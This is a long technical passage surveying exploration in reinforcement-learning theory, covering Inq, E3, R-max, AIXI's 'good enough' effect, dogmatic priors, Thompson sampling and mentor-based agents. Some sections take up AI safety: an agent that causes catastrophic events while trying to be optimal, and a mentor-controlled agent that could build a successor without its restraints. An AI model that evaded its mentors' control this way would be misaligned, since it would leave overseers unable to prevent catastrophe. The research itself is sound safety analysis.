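The simple agent has its guarantee but improves very slowly. After a million steps it still goes down 62 percent of the time, and this figure doesn't fall to 1 percent until step 10⁵⁸. The agent also works only because its exponent matches a run of 29.

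Cohen and colleagues designed the agent Inq to cope with hidden rewards, however many steps of exploration it takes to find them. Inq assigns a prior probability to each computable environment, higher for those that shorter programs can produce, and updates these probabilities as it observes. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. It also considers *expeditions*, which are plans for exploring for m steps. For every m, it finds the expedition that it expects to change its beliefs most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after the expedition and those before. At each step it follows that expedition with a probability proportional to the expected change, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)).

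For 29-step expeditions, the limit is about 1 in 25,000 per step. Inq makes a separate random choice at every step, including whether to continue an expedition it has already begun, so the chance of completing a given one through these choices is at most about 10⁻¹²⁸. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but explain that if Inq were locked into long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often, as it does for the agent that tosses one coin for a whole run.

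The proof works because there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues choose the prior so that its entropy, the average amount of information needed to identify the true environment, is finite. If Inq forever expected to gain a substantial amount of information from 29-step expeditions, it would complete infinitely many of them and learn more than that finite total, which is impossible. So the expected information from expeditions of every length shrinks to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Eventually, Inq can predict the results of any plan of a given length almost perfectly, including plans it doesn't follow, and can choose the best one.

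### What Inq still assumes

Inq needs a *bounded horizon*. For any small share of the total future weight, there must be a fixed number of steps after which at most that share remains, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the weights 1/(k(k+1)) don't. Inq learns to predict the next 100 steps, and the next 1,000, but an agent whose horizon keeps growing may always give significant weight to rewards further ahead than it has learned to predict. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail in that case and, more tentatively, that every other agent would too, but they leave both questions open.

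Inq is also not computable. "A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments" reports that a simple modification of Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out strong optimality for every computable policy, even one that uses chance. The environment can compute the probability of each action under such a policy and reward the less likely one. It can't do this to Inq, because an environment that computed Inq's probabilities would not be computable and so would lie outside the class. Inq's guarantee therefore depends on the agent being computationally more powerful than any environment it could meet.

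For smaller classes, such as a finite list of environments, Inq can be computed. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on square grids, where the agent had to find a cell that gave a reward on 75 percent of visits, and averaged the results over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as two agents known to be weakly optimal. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched one of them, BayesExp, and beat the other, a Thompson-sampling agent, which draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the real one. These tests show that exploring where there is most to learn can be practical. They don't test the theorem, because the agents planned only six steps ahead, far too few to look for a reward that takes 29 steps to reach.

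Even with unlimited computing power, Inq would not fulfill the learn-then-exploit plan, because it never reaches a step after which it only exploits, and it cannot determine how close to optimal it has become.

### An opponent that picks the state

Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* studies a simpler environment, in which whether an agent can become optimal also depends on whether it can randomise. In each round the agent chooses an action while an opponent called Nature chooses a state, and the pair determines the agent's payoff. The payoff table never changes, but the agent doesn't know it at first. Nature may know the table, remember every earlier round and choose states in any way.

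Since Nature's behaviour may follow no pattern, the agent can't expect to predict the best action. Monderer and Tennenholtz set a more modest goal. They measure an action in each state by the ratio of the best payoff available in that state to the payoff the action gives. An action's worst ratio is its largest across the states. The agent succeeds in a round if its ratio in that round is no larger than the smallest worst ratio of any action, and the goal is to succeed in nearly every round in the long run.

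No policy without randomness can do this, even if the agent sees the state after each round. Here are two possible payoff tables:

| Action | Game A, state 1 | Game A, state 2 | Game B, state 1 | Game B, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

In game A, action 1 has a worst ratio of 30 and action 2 has a worst ratio of 5, so action 2 is best. In game B, the worst ratios are 10 for action 1 and 15 for action 2, so action 1 is best. Suppose Nature can predict the agent and always picks the state with the same number as the agent's action. In both games, the agent then sees a payoff of 1 whenever it takes action 1 and 2 whenever it takes action 2, so it behaves identically in both. Action 1 always fails in game A and action 2 always fails in game B, so the agent fails in at least half of the rounds in at least one of the games.

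If the agent randomizes its actions, Nature can't match them every time. Eventually the agent takes action 2 in state 1 and learns from the payoff, 30 or 10, which game it is playing. Monderer and Tennenholtz's policy takes a random action in a small fixed share of rounds. In the rest, it takes the action that looks best from the part of the payoff table it has filled in. With high probability, it succeeds in nearly all rounds from some round K onwards, and K can be the same for every payoff table and every way Nature might play. For two actions, two states and a tolerance of 10 percent for both the share of failed rounds and the chance of exceeding that share, their formula gives a K of about 160,000.

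One number can work in every environment here, despite the earlier results about fixed lengths, because the payoffs contain no noise and the agent has to see each entry of the table only once. The agent still can't stop exploring at round K. Nature can introduce a new state after a million rounds, and the agent will then have to learn the payoffs of its actions in that state.

Randomising is not enough if the agent sees only its own payoffs. In a numerical version of Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, action 1 pays 42, 10 or 2 depending on which of three states Nature picks. Action 2 pays 21, 5 or 1 in those states in one game, and 5, 1 or 21 in the other. If Nature picks each state a third of the time, both games produce the same pattern of payoffs, so the agent cannot tell them apart however long it explores. Yet the action with the smallest worst ratio is action 1 in the first game and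 action 2 in the second.

This failure depends largely on the goal. Action 1 gives twice as much reward as action 2 on average in both games, so an agent that maximized average reward would choose it in both and would never need to know which game it was in. How much an agent has to learn therefore depends on its goal as well as its environment.

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an even clearer example with a less ambitious goal. The agent's *safety level* is the highest payoff it could guarantee in a single round if it knew the table. The agent can reach this level in all but a few rounds without randomising or seeing the states. It tries each action once, then always takes the action whose lowest payoff so far is highest. It never repeats an action that has paid less than the safety level, because at least one other action never pays that little. With n actions, it therefore falls below its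 safety level at most n − 1 times, whatever Nature does. But Nature chooses when the bad payoffs appear, so the agent may never know whether it has made its last mistake.

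## What does exploration cost when actions have lasting effects?

Pulling a slot machine's lever doesn't change the machine, so a bad pull affects only the reward from that pull. In most other settings, actions also change what the agent can do next. The usual model for this is the *Markov decision process*. The environment is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one. Each action leads to a next state and a reward with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A bandit problem is the special case with a single state.

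To work out the best policy, the agent needs statistics on the actions in every state that matters, and it has to reach those states to collect them.

### Random actions may never reach the reward

An agent that pulls two slot machines at random collects data about both at the same rate, but one that acts at random in a Markov decision process may collect nearly all its data near where it started. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an example from Whitehead (1991) in which an agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal even once, where n measures the size of the environment. An agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs only on the order of n² steps.

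A corridor of 20 rooms has the same property. Each room has two unmarked doors, one to the next room and one back to the first, and the only reward lies beyond the last room. An agent that picks doors at random has to pick the right one 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. If it explores for 10,000 steps, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding the reward. Otherwise it has seen no reward, so every policy looks equally good.

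The optimistic agent always walks to the nearest untried door. It takes each wrong door at most once and then has to walk back, so it reaches the reward within 230 steps. With 50 rooms it needs at most 1,325 steps, while the random agent needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ on average. So the line `take an action at random` in the ideal program can fail as badly as the line `until ENOUGH`.

### How long a good policy takes to pay

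Even with better exploration, the agent doesn't know how long it must try a policy before judging it. A policy may earn nothing for a long time and a great deal afterwards, so an agent that tries it briefly will underrate it. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, give an example with two states and only one action. The first state pays nothing and has a small chance at each step of leading to the second, which pays well forever. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and the second state pays one coin per step, the expected average reward reaches 0.9 coins only after about 10,000 steps, even though the agent has nothing to learn or decide.

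The *mixing time* of a policy, written M here, is the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays within a tolerance ε of its long-run average, wherever the agent starts. A learner can't be expected to match the best policy sooner than that policy itself pays off. Kearns and Singh therefore set their agent, E3, the task of coming within ε of the best policy that mixes in M steps, and of doing so in a number of steps that is polynomial in M and the number of states. One version of E3 works as follows:

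1. In a state that the agent doesn't yet know well, take the action it has tried least often there.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, count that state as known.
3. In a known state, compute two plans for the next M steps: the one that earns most while staying among known states, and the one most likely to reach an unknown state.
4. If the second plan has at least a set probability of reaching an unknown state, follow it. Otherwise, follow the first.

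If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the threshold probability is 5 percent. Suppose the best plan earns 0.05 more per step than any plan that stays among known states. The extra reward can come only from runs that leave the known states, and no run averages more than 1 per step, so at least 5 percent of the best plan's runs must leave. If no plan has at least a 5 percent chance of reaching an unknown state, the agent can therefore already earn within 0.05 per step of the best plan.

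This test implements the line `until ENOUGH`, and the agent can run it from its own records. Kearns and Singh note that such an agent explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it starts exploiting. The exploration has to end, because each state becomes known after a limited number of visits.

R-max, the algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, has no explicit switch from exploring to exploiting. The agent keeps a model in which every action it hasn't tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever, and it always follows the best M-step plan for this model. If the plan takes it to unfamiliar actions, it learns something. If not, the agent has stayed where its model is accurate, and because the model never underestimates a policy's reward, the agent earns close to the best possible reward. The agent can't tell in advance which of the two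 will happen. This makes R-max suitable for games, where an opponent may be able to block the way to unfamiliar states, because the opponent can prevent the agent from learning only by letting it earn about as much as it expected.

Both algorithms use M to set how far ahead the agent plans and how many tries are enough. With ten states, an M of 100, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, R-max's formula requires 64 trillion tries of each action in each state. Doubling M multiplies this number by eight. The figure for E3 is about 10¹⁶, before constant factors. Kearns and Singh say they made no serious attempt to reduce their bounds, and that they expect a practical version to do considerably better.

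If M is too small, the agent can stop exploring early. An E3 agent with an M of 10 that stands in the first room of the corridor and already knows the first eleven rooms cannot reach an unknown room in ten steps. It therefore switches to exploitation, although the reward is 20 steps away.

### When nobody supplies the mixing time

An agent that discounts future rewards doesn't need to be told M, because the discount factor determines how far ahead it has to look. With a factor of 0.99, rewards after the next 460 steps carry only 1 percent of the total weight. However, Kearns and Singh point out that the agent can't make up for what they call its "youthful mistakes", since the earliest steps carry the most weight. They guarantee only that it ends up with a near-optimal policy for the state it has reached by then.

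Without discounting, the agent can run the algorithm with M set to 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. Once M passes the true value, every later run is near optimal, and these runs eventually outweigh the losses from the earlier ones. So the agent can achieve near-optimal average reward without knowing the true value of M.

Such an agent never stops raising M, though, and Brafman and Tennenholtz note that this version has no final halting time. Computing each plan also becomes very slow once M is far above the true value. They don't consider this serious, because by then the agent has behaved near-optimally for a very long time. They also think that in a Markov decision process the agent will probably recognise eventually that its model is accurate enough, because it either knows every state or can show that it is unlikely to reach the ones it doesn't know. But the agent can be sure it knows every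 state only if it knows how many there are, and both algorithms take that number as an input.

Measuring the mixing time instead of guessing it may be impractical, because a closely related quantity, the *bias span* H, can be hard to estimate. H is the total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one, if it plays optimally from either. Over M steps, this loss lowers the average reward by at most H/M, so the optimal policy comes within ε of its long-run average after at most H/ε steps. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, show that the number of samples needed to estimate H has no bound that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and on H itself.

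An environment with two rooms shows how this can happen. Each room contains a slot machine that pays about half a coin per pull. To leave the left room, an agent has to wait 10 steps on average for the door to open. Leaving the right room takes 1,000 steps on average. The agent earns nothing while it waits.

If the left machine is slightly better, an agent that starts in the right room waits about 1,000 steps to reach the optimum, which costs it 500 coins. If the right machine is slightly better, the worst start costs only 5 coins. H is therefore about 500 or about 5, depending on which machine is better. By the earlier results on stopping times, finding out which one is better takes at least on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. The gap Δ can be arbitrarily small without changing the size of the environment or the two possible values of H.

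The agent can measure the travel times between the rooms much more easily, by travelling. H is never more than the longest average travel time multiplied by the highest average reward per step, so the agent can use that product as an upper limit on H. This works only if the agent can get from every state to every other.

### Mistakes that last

A *trap* is a situation with poor rewards that the agent can't leave. Neither E3 nor R-max protects an agent from traps. E3 visits every state it can reach in a reasonable time, including traps, and R-max assumes that every unfamiliar action leads to the highest possible reward.

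Their guarantees still hold in such environments because they compare what the agent earns with what a policy earns from its worst starting state, which may be inside a trap. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice by arguing that nobody can expect an agent to guess the right first action when it can't come back to try again. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state remains reachable from every other.

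Two environments show how much reward an agent can lose when its first action has permanent effects. In the first, going left on the first move gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and going right gives 0 at every later step. In the second, the rewards are reversed. If the agent goes left with probability p, then compared with the best policy it loses an average of 1 − p per step in the first environment and p in the second. These losses add up to 1, so whatever its policy, the agent loses at least ½ per step in at least one of them.

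On the slot machines, an agent could reduce its chance of error to any level above zero by exploring for longer. Here the first exploratory move commits the agent permanently, so exploring for longer doesn't help. Even so, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, because after the first move the agent always earns the most it still can.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, is a less artificial example. In each round, the agent and an opponent choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent plays repeatedly against one of two possible opponents. The first always cooperates. The second cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever.

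| Agent's policy | Long-run reward per round against the first opponent | Against the second opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 |

Both opponents cooperate as long as the agent does, so the agent can distinguish them only by defecting. One defection is enough, because the opponent's next move shows which one it is. But against the second opponent, that defection also ends cooperation permanently, and the agent can then earn at most 1 per round instead of 3.

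An agent that starts with random moves runs this experiment almost at once, since the chance that ten random moves include no defection is 1 in 1,024. By the time it has "enough statistics", it knows which opponent it faces, but if it is the second one, the agent can no longer follow the best policy for that opponent.

An agent that never experiments with defecting loses 2 per round against the first opponent, and one that defects even once loses 2 per round against the second. Let p be the probability that the agent ever defects while the opponent keeps cooperating. Its long-run loss per round is then at least 2(1 − p) against the first opponent and 2p against the second, so for any p it loses at least 1 per round against one of them.

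The example depends on the punishment lasting forever. If the second opponent defected for only ten rounds and then forgave the agent, the agent would lose at most 28 points by testing it, because it would gain 2 in the round when it defected and lose at most 3 in each of the next ten, even if it cooperated throughout. It could reduce the loss to 18 by defecting during the punishment. Over a long life, that is a small loss for finding out whether 5 per round is available. Discounting can also remove the difficulty, because with a discount factor below ½ the immediate gain from defecting outweighs all later punishment, so defecting is the better choice against both opponents.

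### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

Suppose the agent must become asymptotically optimal against both opponents. Against the first, it must start defecting at some point with probability one. Until then, it sees the same history against both opponents, so it will also defect against the second with probability one. An agent that meets the requirement therefore provokes permanent punishment from the second opponent, after which it can be asymptotically optimal by defecting forever.

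Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, and that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward doesn't keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum. Under these assumptions, every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one.

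An event is accessible here if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation where following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would produce the event with at least some fixed probability. If this stops being true, the event has become inaccessible.

The proof first shows that the agent must carry out every plan infinitely often, provided it keeps having the opportunity. Suppose the agent keeps having the opportunity to carry out some plan, such as pressing a certain sequence of buttons, but does so only seven times. One computable environment behaves like the true one until the agent carries out the plan for the eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. As in Lattimore and Hutter's proof, the agent never discovers this reward, which contradicts the guarantee.

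If one of those plans has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. Since the attempts never end, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had any means of destroying itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many other abilities to lose every means of self-destruction.

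The assumption about heaven is included because an agent that already gets almost the maximum reward has no reason to try anything else. Cohen and colleagues report that Inq and the other known agents with such guarantees try everything even without this assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which must eventually cause every event they keep having the chance to cause, provided that those chances take up a lasting share of their time.

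Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. The new theorem is stronger because asymptotic optimality, which doesn't count past losses, is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

An obvious objection is that the theorem applies to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, while a sensible agent can exclude most of them. A person has no serious reason to think that the eighth press of a button will bring permanent bliss when the first seven did nothing. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. By never trying it, he gave up the certainty of finding the best policy.

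An agent with a good model of the world can also find safe ways to explore. Someone who tries a new dish in a restaurant doesn't know how good it will taste, but is confident that it isn't poisonous. Cohen and colleagues list existing approaches, including a rule that permits only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state.

Real agents don't need to be optimal in every computable environment, so the objection holds against the theorem as a description of them, but the underlying problem remains. The Prisoner's Dilemma example involves only two opponents, neither far-fetched, and an agent that can't rule out either one faces the same choice, however many strange environments it has dismissed. A rule about returning to the current state doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to know which actions are reversible, and in this game it could learn that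 only by defecting.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that people solve the problem through upbringing. Parents use what they already know to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable. The child might break an arm, but not its neck. By the time the child is on its own, it should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Learning from a mentor

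An agent that can't safely explore everything can aim for a lower standard. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, perhaps a person, choose the next action. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so, much as Inq's exploration does.

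They prove that this probability tends to zero, and that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's if the agent has a bounded horizon. The mentor doesn't have to be close to optimal, and Mentee may do better than the mentor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose mentor always cooperates would meet this standard by earning 3 per round against either opponent.

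However, the guarantee compares Mentee's earnings with what the mentor could earn from Mentee's current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap still satisfies it. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while exploiting if its beliefs about an unfamiliar situation are wrong.

In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, an approximate version of Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the other agents could find the traps only by falling into them,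 although supplying such knowledge is the purpose of a mentor.

A stronger guarantee is possible in a simpler setting. Cohen and colleagues cite Kosoy's work on Markov decision processes in which the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total regret stays finite because the mentor eventually demonstrates everything the agent needs to know.

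In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (April 2026), Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an agent that also tries to be safe while it exploits. Rewards in the true environment lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number the programmer chooses. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident about familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, it can't rule out that −L will follow for ever, so its expected reward drops. Whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

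A larger L makes the agent more cautious. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A probability of 1 percent is therefore enough for the agent to hand control to the mentor when L is 199, and 0.1 percent is enough when L is 1,999.

Mentors also take control at random times so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a period of mentor control starts with probability t^(−1/3), and its length grows slowly with t. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's prospects are at least nearly as good as its best mentor's would be from the same position, except at a share of steps that tends to zero. The share of steps under mentor control also tends to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formulas imply that mentors still choose about 70 percent of actions after a million steps and about 26 percent after a billion.

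The safety result concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If L is large enough for the program's length, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has, so if the mentors never cause a catastrophe of that kind, the agent won't either. The required L doubles with each additional bit of the program, and the bound on how often the agent calls for help out of caution grows in proportion to L.

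Ebtekar and Cohen list several limitations. The agent isn't computable, and they haven't yet tested an approximation. The agent may build a successor that lacks its restraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. Their guarantee also requires the mentors to be safe, even when they take over in situations they would never have got into themselves.

Another limitation of the method is that the agent treats all new events as dangerous, including good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a very short program can detect the agent's first defection. If the mentor always cooperates and L is large enough, the agent never defects, so it earns 3 per round against either opponent. That is the best possible result against the opponent that would have punished it, but the agent never finds out that it could have earned 5 against the opponent that always cooperates.

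## Does a prior tell the agent when to stop exploring?

An agent with a prior and a discount factor can calculate when to stop exploring. For each policy, it averages the discounted reward over all the environments it considers possible, weighted by their prior probabilities, and it follows the policy with the highest average. That policy already specifies when to try an unfamiliar action and when to give up on it, so nobody has to choose a number of steps to fill in the line `until ENOUGH`.

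Such an agent also explores without being told to. *Emergent Exploration*, an undated blog post, gives an example with two places, A and B. A always gives a reward of 0. B either always gives 1 or always gives −1, and the agent considers both equally likely. After visiting B, the agent can stay if the reward is 1 or return to A if it is −1. Over L steps, visiting B yields an average total reward of ½(L − 1), or 49.5 for 100 steps, so the agent visits B just by maximising its expected reward.

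### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose one arm always pays 0.55 coins and the agent knows it. The other pays one coin with an unknown probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent's prior is uniform, so it considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, one coin per step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 coins now, so always pulling the safe arm is worth 5.5.

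After s successes and f failures, the agent's estimate of p is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is ½ at the start, ⅔ after one success and ⅓ after one failure.

A simple plan is to pull the risky arm once, then stay with it after a success and switch to the safe arm after a failure. A success is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.67, or 7 coins. After a failure, the agent pulls the safe arm from the next step on, which is worth 4.95 coins. The average is 5.975 coins, so the agent should try the risky arm.

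If the first pull fails, a second is no longer worthwhile. To see this, suppose that after a success on the second pull, the agent made a third and then learned the exact value of p for free. Even with this help, it could expect only about 6.09 coins from the third pull onwards. After a second failure, it would do best to take the safe arm. The second pull is therefore worth at most

⅓ × (1 + 0.9 × 6.09) + ⅔ × 4.95 ≈ 5.46,

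which is less than 5.5. The agent takes the safe arm, which teaches it nothing about p. At the next step its estimate is still ⅓, so it makes the same choice again, and it never returns to the risky arm.

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a general method for problems of this kind. The *Gittins index* of an arm is the fixed payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment and pulling the arm now with the option to switch to the payment later. If the arms are independent and the discount factor is constant, the agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always pulling the arm with the highest index. It can calculate each index from that arm's records alone.

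The risky arm's index is about 0.703 at the start and about 0.500 after one failure. Both are well above the agent's estimates of p, because a pull also provides information. The safe payment of 0.55 lies between the two indices, so the agent tries the risky arm once and stops if that pull fails.

If p is 0.9, the first pull fails in 10 percent of runs, and the agent then earns 0.55 coins per step forever instead of 0.9. Including runs where the agent gives up after an early success, the chance of abandoning the better arm is about 11 percent. A more patient agent would tolerate more failures, but for any constant discount factor below 1, some number of failures in a row makes it give up, and that many failures can happen unless p is 1.

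Economists call this *incomplete learning*. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a shop that can charge either of two prices and learns from each customer only whether they buy. He proved that if the shop maximises its expected discounted profit, it eventually charges one price for ever, and with positive probability that price is the less profitable one. Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended the result in 2000 to more than two arms and to a wide range of payout distributions.

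### Why the agent has not made a mistake

After the first failure, the agent still gives the risky arm about a 20 percent chance of being better. It stops anyway, because it expects to lose more reward by trying the arm again than it could gain by finding out.

Averaged over the prior, the best policy that has to learn p earns about 6.1 coins, compared with 5.5 for always taking the safe arm and 6.5 for an agent told p in advance. A policy that kept returning to the risky arm would earn more when p is 0.9 but less when p is 0.3, and after a failure the low values of p are more likely.

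Suppose a factory makes risky machines with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the prior is exactly right. In about 10 percent of cases, the agent then abandons a better machine after one pull, but it still earns the highest possible average.

A prior gives the Bayesian agent a time to stop exploring, but that time is best only on average. The agent maximises its average reward over the prior, so it gives up some reward in some environments to gain more in others. The perfect learn-then-exploit agent must instead end up with the better arm in *every* environment, however improbable the prior makes it.

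### AIXI stops exploring

The same thing happens in general environments. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is essentially Inq without the expeditions. It starts from a similar prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

Hutter had conjectured, as Lattimore and Hutter report, that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, which means optimal on average over time in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. A version of his proof appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis. It begins with an environment that has two actions:

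- Exploiting pays ½ at every step.
- Exploring at step t pays nothing for so many steps that only a share 1/t of the agent's future weight remains afterwards.

With a discount factor of 0.9, exploring costs 44 steps without reward at step 100 and 66 steps at step 1,000.

Suppose a Bayesian agent explored infinitely often here. Each time it explored, its true expected reward would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, so it would eventually expect almost nothing when it explores. But the environment is deterministic and consistent with everything the agent has observed, so the agent's probability for it never falls below its prior probability w. Exploiting pays ½ per step in that environment, so the agent always expects at least w/2 from exploiting. Even if w is one in a million, the agent eventually expects less from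 exploring than from exploiting, so it stops exploring.

A second environment can be identical until after the agent has stopped exploring, but from then on exploring would lead to the maximum reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so it earns ½ less than it could at every later step. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The proof works for every prior that gives some probability to each computable environment.

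Cohen and colleagues work through a smaller example in which going up always gives a reward of ½, while going down gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns probability ½ to going down never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible i, starting from 0. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that always going up has value 0.5.

At step 0 the agent assigns a probability of ¼ to down paying immediately. A single try is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent explores. But if it tries down at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that down will ever pay falls to 1/103. Any later try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent goes up forever. A failed try at step 10 would also have been enough to make it stop exploring. The prior assigns a total probability of only about 4 percent to the environments in which down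 starts to pay after step 10, but an agent that stops then will miss the reward in all of them.

A Bayesian agent stops exploring when it expects to lose more than it gains from another try, and this can happen while it is still quite unsure. In the example with the risky arm, the agent stopped with 20 percent of its probability still on the arm it had abandoned. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as naturally stopping its exploration once it is certain enough about the environment, which makes the stopping sound safer than it is.

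Leike's thesis also considers whether AIXI could explore first. An agent that seeks as much information as possible eventually learns to predict the results of every policy, including those it doesn't follow. If it then switched to AIXI's policy, it would be close to optimal. The agent would have to wait until the value of AIXI's policy was close enough to that of the optimal policy. The thesis calls this "an invalid strategy" because the agent can't check the difference without knowing the true environment, so it can't tell when to stop exploring.

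### Priors that lock the agent in

Orseau's agent explores for a while, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior can give some probability to every computable environment and still prevent AIXI from exploring at all.

Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* from an ordinary prior and any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "always pull the right-hand machine". They add one environment to the ordinary prior and give it a very high weight. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation.

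With suitable weights, the agent gives this threatening environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) for some small ε, which is about 99 percent if ε is 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent then expects less than 0.01 per step from any deviation. On the original slot machines, the right-hand machine pays half a coin on average, so the agent keeps pulling it and never tries the left one, which pays 0.6.

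Experience can't correct the belief because, as long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so their relative probabilities never change. The agent disobeys only if its expected reward from obeying falls to about ε. In a task where it earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right.

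This matters for AIXI because its prior depends on the programming language used to measure how simple an environment is. In pure prediction, switching languages changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. For an ε of 0.01, the language that produces the dogmatic prior makes ordinary programs about seven bits longer, so only a very strict limit on the added length would exclude that language.

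The Bayesian agent does, however, become strongly asymptotically optimal whatever its prior if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its horizon keeps growing as it ages. As the horizon grows, a thorough exploration takes up an ever smaller share of the future that the agent cares about. If the horizon has a fixed length, a dogmatic prior can still lock the agent into a suboptimal policy, even in this class of environments.

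### Thompson sampling

The oldest remedy is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, describe a version for general environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, with the probabilities the agent currently assigns.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until only a small share of the future weight remains.
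3. Update the probabilities and repeat, with a smaller share each time.

With the safe and risky arms, the agent can draw a new value of p before every pull. After one failure, about 20 percent of draws exceed 0.55, so the agent returns to the risky arm after about five steps on average. After five failures in a row, 0.8 percent of draws exceed 0.55. This share never reaches zero, so if p is 0.9, the agent always gets another chance to discover that. In Cohen and colleagues' example, about one draw in 103 after the failure at step 100 would be an environment with a hidden reward.

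In general, the true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent draws it infinitely often and follows its best policy each time. A false environment that predicts too much reward loses probability when the agent draws it, follows its best policy and receives less than predicted. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimum tends to zero in every environment on its list, whatever the prior and the discount function. This is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, because the agent may still fall noticeably below the optimum again and again, although the chance of this at any given late step becomes tiny.

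Each draw, like the earlier bursts of exploration, has to last long enough to uncover hidden rewards. The programmer must still decide how quickly the shares in step 2 shrink. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter list a similar schedule for BayesExp, the Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Neither schedule has to fit the environment exactly, because neither agent stops exploring for good.

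Leike and colleagues also show that average regret per step tends to zero under Thompson sampling if the agent can recover from mistakes and loses less reward in doing so over time. Without that assumption, the agent may still fall into a trap.

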